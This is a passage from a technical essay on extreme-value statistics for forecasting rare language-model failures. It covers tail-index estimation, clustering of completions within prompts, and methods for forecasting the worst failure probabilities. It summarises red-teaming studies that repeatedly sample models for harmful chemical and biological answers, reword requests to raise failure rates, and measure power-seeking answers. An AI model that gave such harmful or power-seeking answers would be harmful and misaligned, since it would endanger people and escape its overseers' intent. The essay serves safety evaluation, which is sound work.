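Random selection works if it happens before anyone sees the scores. An evaluator who draws one completion from each prompt gets independent scores from the population distribution, provided the prompts are independent. A prompt whose completions exceed $u$ 90% of the time then produces an exceedance nine times as often as one whose completions exceed it 10% of the time, which is the correct weighting. The evaluator can use the ordinary Hill estimate and error bar without identifying clusters or inflating the variance.

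This design makes the best use of a fixed number of completions when prompts are freely available. With 10,000 prompts and one completion of each, the evaluator expects 500 exceedances, and the standard error of 0.022 is correct. The standard error calculated earlier for 200 prompts and 50 completions of each was 0.143.

Good prompts often take work to write and check. Suppose that each prompt costs as much as $a$ completions. For a fixed budget and threshold, the design effect $1 + (m-1)\chi$ implies that the variance is smallest when the number of completions per prompt is close to

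$$m = \sqrt{a\,\frac{1-\chi}{\chi}}.$$

With $\chi = 40/49$, one completion per prompt is best unless a prompt costs more than about nine times as much as a completion. Even if it costs 100 times as much, five completions per prompt are enough.

An evaluator who draws only one completion per prompt cannot estimate $\chi$ or any prompt's exceedance probability, because both require repeated draws from the same prompt. A small pilot with several completions per prompt can provide an estimate of $\chi$ before the evaluator draws the remaining completions.

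## Third view: model the dependence and analyse what remains

An analyst who knows why extremes cluster can try to remove the cause. Suppose each value of a series is 0.8 times the previous one plus independent noise. After a shock of 100, the series runs roughly 100, 80, 64, 51, so one shock produces four exceedances of a threshold of 50. Subtracting 0.8 times the previous value from each observation leaves one residual of about 100 and three small ones. These residuals are the noise terms, so they are independent, and the ordinary Hill estimate and its error bar apply to them.

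### Residuals of an autoregression

The method requires the noise to have the same tail index as the series. In a linear series it does. The autoregression $X_t = \varphi X_{t-1} + Z_t$ is a sum of past shocks, $Z_t + \varphi Z_{t-1} + \varphi^2 Z_{t-2} + \dots$, and when such a sum is very large, a single term usually accounts for nearly all of it. Multiplying a shock by a constant leaves its exponent alone. For $0 \le \varphi < 1$, adding up the contributions gives

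$$\frac{P(X > x)}{P(Z > x)} \to 1 + \varphi^{\alpha} + \varphi^{2\alpha} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\varphi^{\alpha}}.$$

Resnick and Stărică pointed out in 1995 that the residuals of an autoregression can be used to estimate the index, and in 1997 they derived the error of the estimate. Their procedure fits the coefficients, computes the residuals and applies the Hill estimator to the $k$ largest absolute residuals. As Drees reports their result, $\sqrt{k}(\hat\gamma - \gamma)$ is normal in the limit with variance $\gamma^2$, as for independent data. Error in the fitted coefficient leaves a small multiple of $X_{t-1}$ in each residual. This remainder is negligible next to the largest residuals because the coefficient is fitted to the whole sample, while the tail is estimated from only the extremes. Allen and Datta (1999), in *Estimation of the index parameter for autoregressive data using the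 estimated innovations*, proved consistency and a normal limit for another tail estimator applied to such residuals.

For $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the variance inflation factor of the direct estimate is 4.56, so its standard error is more than twice that of the residual-based estimate at the same $k$. Resnick and Stărică concluded that applying the Hill estimator directly to an autoregression is less efficient than fitting the model first.

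Jonathan Hill (2015) extended the theory well beyond autoregressions in *Tail Index Estimation for a Filtered Dependent Time Series*. He proved that the Hill estimator has a normal limit on many kinds of filtered data, including the residuals of regressions and volatility models. The filter may be misspecified, and its coefficients may converge more slowly than usual. However, the limit concerns the tail of the filtered series. If the filter is wrong, the residuals may still cluster, in which case the analyst needs a corrected variance.

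### Each method at its own best threshold

Drees objects that comparing the direct and residual-based estimators at equal $k$ is unfair, because it sets a lower threshold for the residuals than for the series. With $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the series exceeds a high level 2.78 times as often as the noise does. If 500 values of the series exceed $u$, only about 180 noise terms do, one for each cluster. To use 500 residuals, the analyst must lower the threshold to about $0.6u$. At the common threshold $u$, the variance of the direct estimator is only 1.64 times that of the residual-based one, which is also its ratio to the variance of the estimator based on cluster maxima.

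Whether the lower threshold is suitable for the residuals depends on how quickly the tails of the noise and the series approach a power law. Drees shows that these rates can matter more than any constant factor in the variance. If the noise approaches its power law more slowly than the series does, the best attainable error of the residual-based estimate also shrinks more slowly, and the estimate's efficiency relative to the direct estimate tends to zero. If the series is slower, the direct estimate is inefficient in the same sense. Drees notes that the relation between the two rates is unknown for general linear series.

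It is known for a family that includes shifted Pareto noise. There the smallest RMSE of the residual-based Hill estimate, divided by that of the direct one, is

$$\left[\frac{1-\varphi^{\alpha+1}}{(1-\varphi^{\alpha})(1+\varphi^{\alpha})^{\gamma}}\right]^{1/(1+2\gamma)}.$$

For $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.3$ this is 1.03, so the direct method is very slightly better. (Drees prints the square of this expression, which is the ratio of mean squared errors, but reports the correct 1.03.)

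Drees then ran simulations with series of 2,000 values, $\varphi = 0.8$ and two kinds of symmetric noise. Noise A follows an exact power law beyond $\pm 1$, with $\gamma = 0.5$. This suits the residual method because the residuals have almost no bias at any threshold. Noise B is a Pareto distribution with $\gamma = 0.3$, shifted to start at zero, so the power law becomes accurate only far into the tail.

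The target was the 0.999 quantile of the series, about 37.9 with noise A and 7.3 with noise B. The direct method extrapolates from the largest observations. The residual method extrapolates from the largest residuals to estimate a quantile of the noise, then converts it to a quantile of the series using the ratio $1/(1-\varphi^{\alpha})$ with estimated $\varphi$ and $\alpha$. Each method used the $k$ that minimised its own RMSE, which is possible only in a simulation.

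With noise A, the residual method had a much smaller error than the direct method, 6.1 against 15.4. It also worked reasonably well for every $k$ from 150 to 750, whereas the direct estimate got worse quickly outside the range from 200 to 300. This matters because an analyst has to choose $k$ without knowing the answer. With noise B, the direct method was somewhat better, at 2.7 against 3.2. So if the model is right, the residual method can reduce the error by more than it might increase it.

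### A series that is almost linear

The ranking changed when Drees added a small nonlinear term:

$$X_t = 0.8\,X_{t-1} + 0.6\,\mathrm{sgn}(X_{t-1})\,\log\big(\max(|X_{t-1}|, 1)\big) + Z_t.$$

The extra term pushes the series further in the direction of its last value. In a scatterplot of successive values, it looks like an ordinary autoregression with a higher coefficient. Drees fitted a linear model to series with noise B and tested the residuals for remaining dependence at the 5% level. The standard turning point and difference-sign tests each rejected the model with probability below 6%. The portmanteau test, which measures leftover autocorrelation, rejected it with probability at most about 13%.

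The table gives the errors of the quantile estimates for all four series.

| Series | Noise | Direct: RMSE | Bias | Best $k$ | Residuals: RMSE | Bias | Best $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A | 15.4 | 3.3 | 249 | 6.1 | −0.6 | 662 |
| Linear | B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 73 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 25 |
| Nonlinear | A | 11.9 | 0.0 | 247 | 14.9 | 9.2 | 462 |
| Nonlinear | B | 2.1 | 0.0 | 99 | 15.4 | 9.5 | 22 |

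For the nonlinear series with noise B, the residual method's error was more than seven times the direct method's. Drees plotted the distribution of the estimates, and the residual-based ones were widely spread and strongly skewed towards values that were too high, so a few unusual samples do not explain the larger error.

The residual method's first problem is the fitted coefficient, which was 0.982 in a typical series with noise B. The fit mainly reflects observations of moderate size, where the logarithmic term matters. At $X_{t-1} = 10$, the next value is on average 0.94 times the last. At $X_{t-1} = 100$ the factor is 0.83, and it approaches 0.8 for larger values. The residual method applies the same fitted coefficient to the extremes, even though they shrink faster than it implies.

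The conversion from noise to series is extremely sensitive to the coefficient when the coefficient is near 1. In the limit formula, the quantile of the series is $(1-\varphi^{1/\gamma})^{-\gamma}$ times that of the noise. With $\gamma = 0.3$, this factor is 1.21 for $\varphi = 0.8$ but 2.34 for $\varphi = 0.982$. Moving the fitted coefficient from 0.97 to 0.99 raises the estimate by 38%, and this sensitivity accounts for much of the spread and the skewness.

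The wrong coefficient also creates false extremes. A value of −50 is followed on average by about −42, but the fitted line predicts −49. This leaves a residual of about +7 that did not come from a shock.

These are errors in a quantile, so they overstate the danger for someone who wants only $\gamma$. The Hill estimate from the residuals is distorted by the false extremes but needs no conversion. Drees also tried only one kind of departure from linearity. But the experiment shows that passing the usual tests gives little protection, because they depend mostly on ordinary observations. A better safeguard is to compute the direct estimate as well. In a linear series both methods estimate the same $\gamma$, so a large gap between them suggests that the linear model may be wrong.

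### Filtering out volatility

Drees considers the residual approach even more problematic for nonlinear models, where the tail of the noise need not be the tail of the series. The most common example is GARCH, a model of financial returns in which

$$X_t = \sigma_t \varepsilon_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \lambda_0 + \lambda_1 X_{t-1}^2 + \lambda_2 \sigma_{t-1}^2.$$

The noise $\varepsilon_t$ is independent from day to day, and the volatility $\sigma_t$ rises after large moves. Dividing each return by its estimated volatility gives the residuals.

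This approach removes clusters very well. Kiriliouk and Zhou (2024), in *Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series*, studied 15,605 daily losses on the S&P 500 share index from 1961 to 2022. They estimated an extremal index of 0.198, which corresponds to clusters of about five extreme losses. Keeping only every fifth day raised the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.50, depending on the weekday. Keeping the largest moves and deleting everything within twenty trading days of them raised it to 0.44. After they filtered the returns with an autoregressive GARCH model, the data were compatible with an extremal index of 1 over a wide range of block sizes. Kim and Lee (2014), in *On the tail index inference for heavy-tailed GARCH-type innovations*, proved that smoothed Hill plots of residuals from such models behave in the limit as they do for independent data.

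But the filter changed the tail. Kiriliouk and Zhou's Hill estimate of $\alpha$ was 2.95 for the raw losses and 4.05 for the residuals. When extrapolating, an event a hundred times rarer is about 4.8 times as large with the raw-loss estimate and 3.1 times as large with the residual estimate.

Sun and Zhou (2012), in *How to apply GARCH model in risk management?*, explain where the extra weight comes from. A GARCH series has a power-law tail whatever the distribution of its noise, with $\alpha = 2\kappa$, where $\kappa$ solves

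$$E\big[(\lambda_1 \varepsilon_t^2 + \lambda_2)^{\kappa}\big] = 1.$$

With normal noise, $\lambda_2 = 0$ and $\lambda_1 = 1/\sqrt{3}$, the solution is $\kappa = 2$ because $E[\varepsilon_t^4] = 3$. The series therefore has $\alpha = 4$, although the noise has no power-law tail. When several fairly large shocks occur in a row, each multiplies the volatility, and these products make up the tail, so dividing the series by its volatility removes them.

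The residuals can also look heavier-tailed than the true noise. Sun and Zhou simulated a GARCH series with normal noise, using coefficients fitted to S&P 500 returns, and the estimated residuals looked heavy-tailed. One reason is that the analyst has to guess the volatility on the first day. Even with the correct coefficients, the resulting error in $\sigma_t^2$ is multiplied by $\lambda_2$ each day. With Kiriliouk and Zhou's fitted value of 0.894, about a tenth of the error remains after twenty days.

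Filtering is the right choice for a trader who knows today's volatility and wants to estimate tomorrow's risk. A regulator setting long-run capital requirements instead needs the risk averaged over calm and turbulent periods. Kiriliouk and Zhou forecast the daily loss that should be exceeded on one day in a hundred, or 2.5 times in 250 trading days. Actual losses exceeded the forecasts based on raw losses 3.64 times on average, and exceeded those that combined the residual tail with current volatility 2.78 times.

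### Dividing out the prompt

In repeated sampling, the prompt corresponds to the volatility. A simple model of the risk score of completion $j$ of prompt $i$ is

$$X_{ij} = A_i B_{ij},$$

where the prompt effect $A_i$ is common to all completions of the prompt, and the draw effects $B_{ij}$ are independent with the same distribution for every prompt. Dividing each score by the median score of its prompt cancels $A_i$. What remains is the draw effect relative to its own median, and because the Hill estimator uses only ratios, that constant doesn't matter. The sample median is not exact, but with 50 completions the error is modest, about 7% if the draw effect follows an exact power law with $\gamma = 0.5$.

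Another option is to give each prompt its own high threshold. *Time-Varying Tails* (2026) applies this idea to time series, re-estimating the threshold at each point in time so that a change in volatility is not mistaken for a change in the shape of the tail. In the running example, one could divide each prompt's five highest scores by its sixth highest. If the draw effect has a power-law tail with $\gamma = 0.5$ above that sixth score, the average of the 1,000 log ratios has a standard error of 0.016, compared with 0.143 for the pooled estimate.

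This precision may belong to the wrong quantity. Suppose the completions of one prompt score between 0.5 and 1.5, with a median of 1, and those of another between 20 and 60, with a median of 40. After division, both sets run from 0.5 to 1.5, and nothing shows that the second prompt is forty times as dangerous. Now let the prompt effect follow an exact power law, $P(A_i > x) = x^{-2}$ for $x \ge 1$, and let the draw effect be uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. For $x \ge 1.5$,

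$$P(X_{ij} > x) = E[B_{ij}^2]\,x^{-2} = 1.08\,x^{-2}.$$

The scores have $\gamma = 0.5$, but the normalised scores never exceed 1.5, so the analyst's division has removed the entire power-law tail.

Dividing out the prompt effect preserves the tail index of the scores if the draw effect has the heavier tail. The analyst cannot tell from the normalised scores whether it does, because they no longer contain the prompt effect. That would require a separate analysis of the medians, and there are only 200 of them, so the small number of independent prompts still limits what can be inferred about scores on new prompts. For a prompt whose typical score is already known, the normalised tail is the relevant one, just as the residual tail is for tomorrow's loss.

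The model also needs checking. If prompts differ only in scale, the 500 largest normalised scores should fall on about 185 of the 200 prompts, the number expected by chance. If they still bunch on a few prompts, the prompts also differ in the shape of their distributions. This is likely when a language model refuses most requests and occasionally complies. Dividing by the median can then rank a nearly harmless completion above a very harmful one. For example, a completion that scores 1 on a prompt with a median of 0.01 has a normalised score of 100, while one that scores 500 on a prompt with a median of 10 has a normalised score of only 50.

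### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates how prompts vary instead of dividing the variation out. It has one distribution for the scores of a prompt's completions and another for how that distribution's parameters vary across prompts. Beta models of per-prompt success rates use this approach to model how often each prompt fails, and here it is used to model how heavy the tail of each prompt's scores is.

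Momoki and Yoshida (2023), in *Mixed effects models for extreme value index regression*, developed such a model for groups of heavy-tailed data and applied it to the returns of 413 cryptocurrencies. Without covariates, group $i$ has its own extreme value index,

$$\gamma_i = \exp(\mu + V_i), \qquad V_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

The data from all groups determine $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and each group's estimate combines that group's exceedances with what is typical of the others. This could help with prompts, because a Hill estimate from five exceedances on one prompt has a standard error of 45% of $\gamma$.

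How much the model helps depends on what the analyst knows about the groups. Momoki and Yoshida (2026), in *Small area estimation of dependent extreme value indices*, simulated 1,000 groups with indices between 0.2 and 0.7 and 50 exact Pareto values in each. A model that treated the groups as unrelated lowered the mean squared error by only 13% compared with separate Hill estimates. When the model used the fact that groups with neighbouring labels have similar indices, the error fell by a factor of nearly 30. With 200 values per group, the corresponding reductions were 4% and a factor of about 20.

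The large gain came from a very favourable case, in which the index varied smoothly along the labels. The user has to supply the correlations between groups because the model does not estimate them. Distance on a map is a natural guide to these correlations for weather stations. A shared template might be a guide for prompts, but an evaluator would need evidence that prompts with the same template have similar tails.

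The model also requires a positive $\gamma_i$ in every group. Momoki and Yoshida removed 60 of 1,198 stations from their analysis of Japanese rainfall because a test rejected this condition there. Their theory requires the groups to have comparable numbers of exceedances, which rules out a common threshold when 180 of 200 prompts never cross it. With $n$ unrelated groups, the standard error of $\mu$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so more completions of the same prompts would not reduce it.

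The normal distribution of $V_i$ becomes a strong assumption when the conclusion concerns new prompts. It implies that for any value $g$, however large, some positive fraction $q$ of prompts has an index $\gamma_i$ above $g$. If all prompts cross $u$ equally often, the share of exceedances of $u$ that also exceed $x$ is at least $q\,(x/u)^{-1/g}$. The population therefore has a heavier tail than any power law, even though each prompt has a power-law tail.

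When $\sigma$ is small, this appears only far out in the tail, but that is where the evaluator wants to extrapolate. With a median index of 0.5 and $\sigma = 0.27$, close to the values fitted to the cryptocurrencies, one prompt in a thousand has an index above 1.15, and such prompts eventually dominate the tail. A sample of 200 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, so the estimate of the far tail would depend on the assumed normal curve.

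## Fourth view: treat each prompt's failure probability as the observation

The fourth view uses one number per prompt as the data, the probability that a completion of that prompt fails. This is simpler than a hierarchical model, which describes how the whole distribution of scores varies from prompt to prompt. A failure is whatever the evaluator wants to avoid, such as a score above $u$ or a completion that a judge labels harmful. When failure means a score above $u$, the failure probability is the prompt exceedance probability $p_i(u)$.

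### The case for one number per prompt

Clustering is no longer a problem on this view, because the completions of a prompt are repeated measurements of one quantity, the prompt's failure probability. If the evaluator draws the prompts independently, their failure probabilities are also independent, so the theory for independent data applies without an inflation factor, a declustering rule or a model of the dependence. The sample size is the number of prompts, 200 in the running example, regardless of how many completions are drawn from each.

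The highest failure probability is also useful in itself, because anyone who finds a prompt that fails 90% of the time can use it again. Failure probabilities are informative even before a failure occurs. If the probabilities in a set of prompts range from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, a single completion of each prompt would almost certainly show no failure, but the probabilities would still show how quickly the risk rises towards the worst prompts. Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on this idea.

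### A line through the ten highest

Their method starts with an estimate of the failure probability $p$ for each of $n$ prompts. It then puts each probability on a new scale,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

On this scale, probabilities of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 become −1.93, −1.53, −0.83, 0.37 and 2.25. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so every forecast made on it converts back to a valid probability.

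The next step uses only the ten highest values of $\psi$. About $i$ prompts in $n+1$ should score at least as high as the $i$-th highest, which gives ten estimates of how rare such scores are. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms of these estimates by least squares:

$$\log P(\psi > x) \approx \eta - \lambda x.$$

To forecast the highest failure probability among $n'$ new prompts, they extend the line to the point where the probability on the left is $1/n'$. Converted back, the forecast satisfies

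$$-\log p = e^{-\eta/\lambda}\,(n')^{-1/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the fitted line has $\lambda = 5$ and puts the worst of 1,000 prompts at $p = 0.01$, so that $-\log p = 4.61$. For the worst of 100,000 prompts, $-\log p$ is multiplied by $100^{-1/5} = 0.40$ and falls to 1.83, which gives a forecast of $p = 0.16$.

Fitting the line amounts to estimating a tail index. If the line is exact, the quantity $1/(-\log p) = e^{\psi}$ exceeds $y$ with probability $e^{\eta} y^{-\lambda}$, so it has a power-law tail with index $\lambda$. One could therefore apply the Hill estimator to the transformed probabilities, and its usual error bar would be correct. With ten values, that error is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, of the estimate. A least-squares slope has about twice the variance of the Hill estimate in large samples, so its error is closer to 45%. In the example, raising $1/\lambda$ by 45% changes the forecast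 from 0.16 to 0.30, and lowering it by 45% changes the forecast to 0.06.

It is less clear why the line should be straight. Extreme value theory allows three kinds of limit for the maximum of a large sample, and a straight line on the $\psi$ scale corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues prefer the straight line by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, where log loss falls linearly with log compute. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but the evidence for it has to come from how accurate its forecasts are.

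### Forecasts and outcomes

In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, seeking information about making or handling it. In most tests, failure meant producing one particular harmful sentence. The evaluator can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence from the model's probabilities for each word, so these values of $p$ contain no sampling error. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the results for 10,000 or more. For comparison, they also extrapolated from a normal distribution fitted to all the values of $\psi$.

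The table gives the average size of the error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The second row uses the probability of a single keyword instead of the whole sentence.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability among new prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a given failure probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
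| Probability of at least one failure when each prompt is used once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Most forecasts of the highest probability were closer than that, with 72% falling within a factor of ten, and 86% doing so when the method extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution, which favours the line for safety purposes.

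The third row describes a different risk from the first. If 100,000 prompts each fail with probability 0.0001, using each once produces ten failures on average, though no single prompt is dangerous. The expected number of failures depends only on the mean of $p$, so the highest probabilities affect it only by raising the mean.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for an application, and measured how often the model chose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05 with the line and 0.12 with the normal distribution. When they combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, however, the error was 0.07 with the line and 0.06 with the normal distribution.

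Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method independently in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, with less encouraging results. They used real user messages labelled for toxicity and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest failure probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast that was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others.

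They also worked out where such errors come from. One part is noise, whose distribution is the same for every model apart from its scale. With ten points, noise tends to make the forecast too high, because the highest score in a sample is on average rarer than its assumed position implies. This fits the finding that only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Another part arises when the tail curves, which makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than the line and too high if it is lighter.

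The last source of error, and the most worrying for an evaluator, is a rare kind of prompt missing from the sample. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a kind that fails far more often than the rest. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the ordinary prompts, but 100,000 new prompts will contain about ten. The unseen eleventh large prompt in the running example posed the same problem, and treating prompts as the unit does not reveal it. Schwarzer and Niekum concluded that no forecaster can fix this if common prompts carry little information about rare ones, and they trained the models themselves to have more predictable tails.

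The slope therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), remark that the law Jones and colleagues observed may reflect the spread of harmfulness among the prompts in a dataset more than the spread of a model's outputs. Prompts that one model wrote from one instruction are independent draws, as the theory requires, but the population they are drawn from may not resemble the prompts of any real group of users.

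### Ten thousand completions of each request

A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Angell and colleagues instead had a judge decide whether each completion was harmful, so they had to estimate the failure probabilities by sampling. They sampled 10,000 completions for each of 313 requests, and the results show how much harmful behavior a single answer can miss. The first column below gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word and so gives one fixed answer.

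| Model | Harmful answer under greedy decoding | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is not a failure rate, and one harmful answer in 10,000 may be a small risk. But the ranking of the models can depend on the number of completions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 completions.

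Three million completions per model is too many for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduced the number by importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They drew completions from an altered version of the model that fails more often, and weighted each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure probability, and its error is small if the two models are not too different. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer completions, and 500 completions were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001.

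Because their estimates needed less computation, they could measure how much a failure probability depends on the wording. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewrites often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of a subset of 100 requests drew a harmful answer within 100 completions in their original wording, compared with 61% in the wording with the highest estimated risk. The failure probability in the fourth view therefore applies only to a prompt's exact wording, and testing each request in a single wording gives little information about the highest failure probabilities that users will encounter.

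Angell and colleagues then used the 7,725 rewrites to forecast the risk of unseen prompts. They put a random 30% in an evaluation set and estimated $F(\tau)$, the share of prompts with a failure probability of at most $\tau$. If $n'$ new prompts are independent, then

$$P(\text{highest failure probability} > \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^{n'}.$$

The forecasts agreed well with the results for the other 70%. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, because it uses the observed shares directly instead of a fitted extreme value distribution. But it cannot extrapolate beyond the sample. For any $\tau$ above the highest probability in the evaluation set, the estimate of $F(\tau)$ is 1, so the forecast risk is zero no matter how many prompts follow.

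The test was also easier than it looks, because practically every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of a request that the evaluation had covered. With 25 rewrites of each request and a random split, the chance that none of a given request's rewrites falls in the evaluation set is about $0.7^{25}$, or one in 7,000. The experiment therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests. Testing forecasts for new requests would require keeping all the rewrites of a request on the same side of the split, and the number of independent observations would be nearer 309 than 7,725. Changing the unit from completion to prompt removes the clustering of completions within a prompt, but not any clustering among prompts, such as rewrites of the same request.

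### A Beta distribution for the probabilities

An evaluator can also assume a shape for the whole distribution of failure probabilities. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. (They write $\alpha$ for $a$, which has nothing to do with the tail index.) Given $p$, the number of failures in $m$ completions is binomial. Averaging over $p$ gives the probability of $j$ failures on a prompt,

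$$P(j \text{ failures}) = \binom{m}{j}\,\frac{B(j+a,\; m-j+b)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. They chose the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed counts most probable.

Their question was how many of the requests fail at least once if someone tries each of them $t$ times. A request with failure probability $p$ survives all $t$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^t$. Averaged over the Beta distribution, this becomes, for large $t$,

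$$P(\text{no failure in } t \text{ attempts}) \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,t^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The requests that survive are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/t$, and the share of a Beta distribution below $1/t$ is proportional to $t^{-a}$. In practice, Feng and colleagues take the share observed to survive $m$ attempts and multiply it by $(m/t)^a$. If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and $a = 0.5$, then $0.4 \times (100/1000)^{0.5}$, or about 13%, should survive 1,000.

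They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with two models, two judges and three ways of generating attempts. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the percentage of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Inserting each request's observed failure rate into $1-(1-p)^t$ gave an average error of 12.04 points, because this method treats every request without a failure in 100 attempts as safe. The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the poor fit was usually due to too many requests that almost always or almost never failed.

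Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, had shown that the result does not depend on the Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the share of prompts that survive $t$ attempts without a failure falls like $t^{-a}$ if and only if the density of $p$ behaves like $p^{a-1}$ near zero. The law therefore depends on the prompts that hardly ever fail, and it is used to forecast the results of more attempts at the same prompts. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest failure probabilities among prompts not yet tried.

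Near the upper end, $p = 1$, the Beta model's density is proportional to $(1-p)^{b-1}$, and $-\log p$ is close to $1-p$, so the probability that $1/(-\log p)$ exceeds $y$ falls like $y^{-b}$. This is the straight line of Jones and colleagues, with $\lambda = b$. But the limit applies only to prompts that nearly always fail, and in many evaluations no prompt comes close. Schaeffer and colleagues had to add a parameter for the maximum of the distribution, because most of the distributions they examined stopped at a value such as 0.01 or 0.1. A standard Beta distribution always extends to 1, so it can fit the lower end very well and still predict, for a large enough set of new prompts, failure probabilities for which there is no evidence.

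### A hundred completions and a probability of 0.001

When an evaluator estimates $p$ by counting failures, the estimate can only be a multiple of $1/m$, which badly distorts the upper tail of the estimates when failures are rare. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a failure probability of exactly 0.001, and the evaluator draws 100 completions of each. Each prompt has 0.1 failures on average, and the estimates come out as follows.

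| Failures in 100 completions | Estimated probability | Expected number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 904.8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 90.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4.5 |
| 3 or more | 0.03 or more | 0.2 |

Typically, about five of the ten highest estimates will be 0.02 and the other five will be 0.01. All ten prompts have a true probability of 0.001, so these estimates are 10 to 20 times too high. A line through these ten points has $\lambda = 6.8$, and extrapolating it gives a probability of 0.18 for the worst of 100,000 prompts, although the true value is 0.001 for every prompt.

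Each estimate is right on average. The variance of the estimates across prompts is the variance of the true probabilities, which is zero here, plus the average of $p(1-p)/m$. The second term gives a standard deviation of 0.0032, three times the true probability, so the ten highest estimates belong to the prompts whose samples happened to produce the most failures. Testing more prompts makes this worse, because the highest of 10,000 estimates tends to be higher than the highest of 1,000.

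In their repeated-sampling experiments, Jones and colleagues drew 100 completions of each prompt, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had any failure. Their forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for taking the highest value in the evaluation set. They could not fit the normal distribution because too many estimates were zero, which makes $\psi$ minus infinity. However, they measured the new prompts with the same small number of completions, so a forecast could be right about the highest estimate and wrong about the highest probability. The effect was probably limited, since many of the highest probabilities were large. At $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation of an estimate from 100 completions is only 0.05. At probabilities near 0.001, the same agreement between forecasts and estimates would be very weak evidence that the forecasts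 were accurate.

Drawing more completions per prompt reduces the error, but small probabilities require many. With $m$ completions, the relative error of an estimate of $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{mp}$, so reducing it to 30% at $p = 0.001$ takes about 11,000 completions per prompt. Even with the 10,000 that Angell and colleagues used, the error at $p = 0.0001$ is as large as the probability itself. Their saving by a factor of 10 to 20 matters most for probabilities this small.

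Resampling only the prompts with the highest observed failure rates takes fewer completions than resampling all of them. In the example, the evaluator could draw 1,000 fresh completions for each of the ten leading prompts, a tenth as many completions as in the first round, and discard the first 100 when estimating. Each prompt would have about one failure, and the apparent danger would disappear. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the highest, but an estimate that includes the early draws keeps part of the bias. With either method, the first round can miss a bad prompt, since one that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of no failures in 100 completions.

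Another approach uses the counts to estimate the distribution of $p$ across prompts, without estimating $p$ for each one. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) illustrates why this can work. Suppose we flip each of many coins twice, and the four possible results are equally common. We learn almost nothing about any one coin, but the share of coins with two heads, 1/4, estimates the mean of $p^2$. The mean of $p$ is 1/2, so the variance of $p$ is zero and all the coins must be fair. Similarly, the counts in the table are what we would expect if every prompt had a failure probability of 0.001, and a model such as the Beta-binomial, fitted to the counts, would find almost no spread. Feng and colleagues warn against fitting a distribution to the observed rates as if they were exact. Schaeffer and colleagues avoid this by requiring only that the fitted distribution reproduce the number of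 prompts with too few failures to measure.

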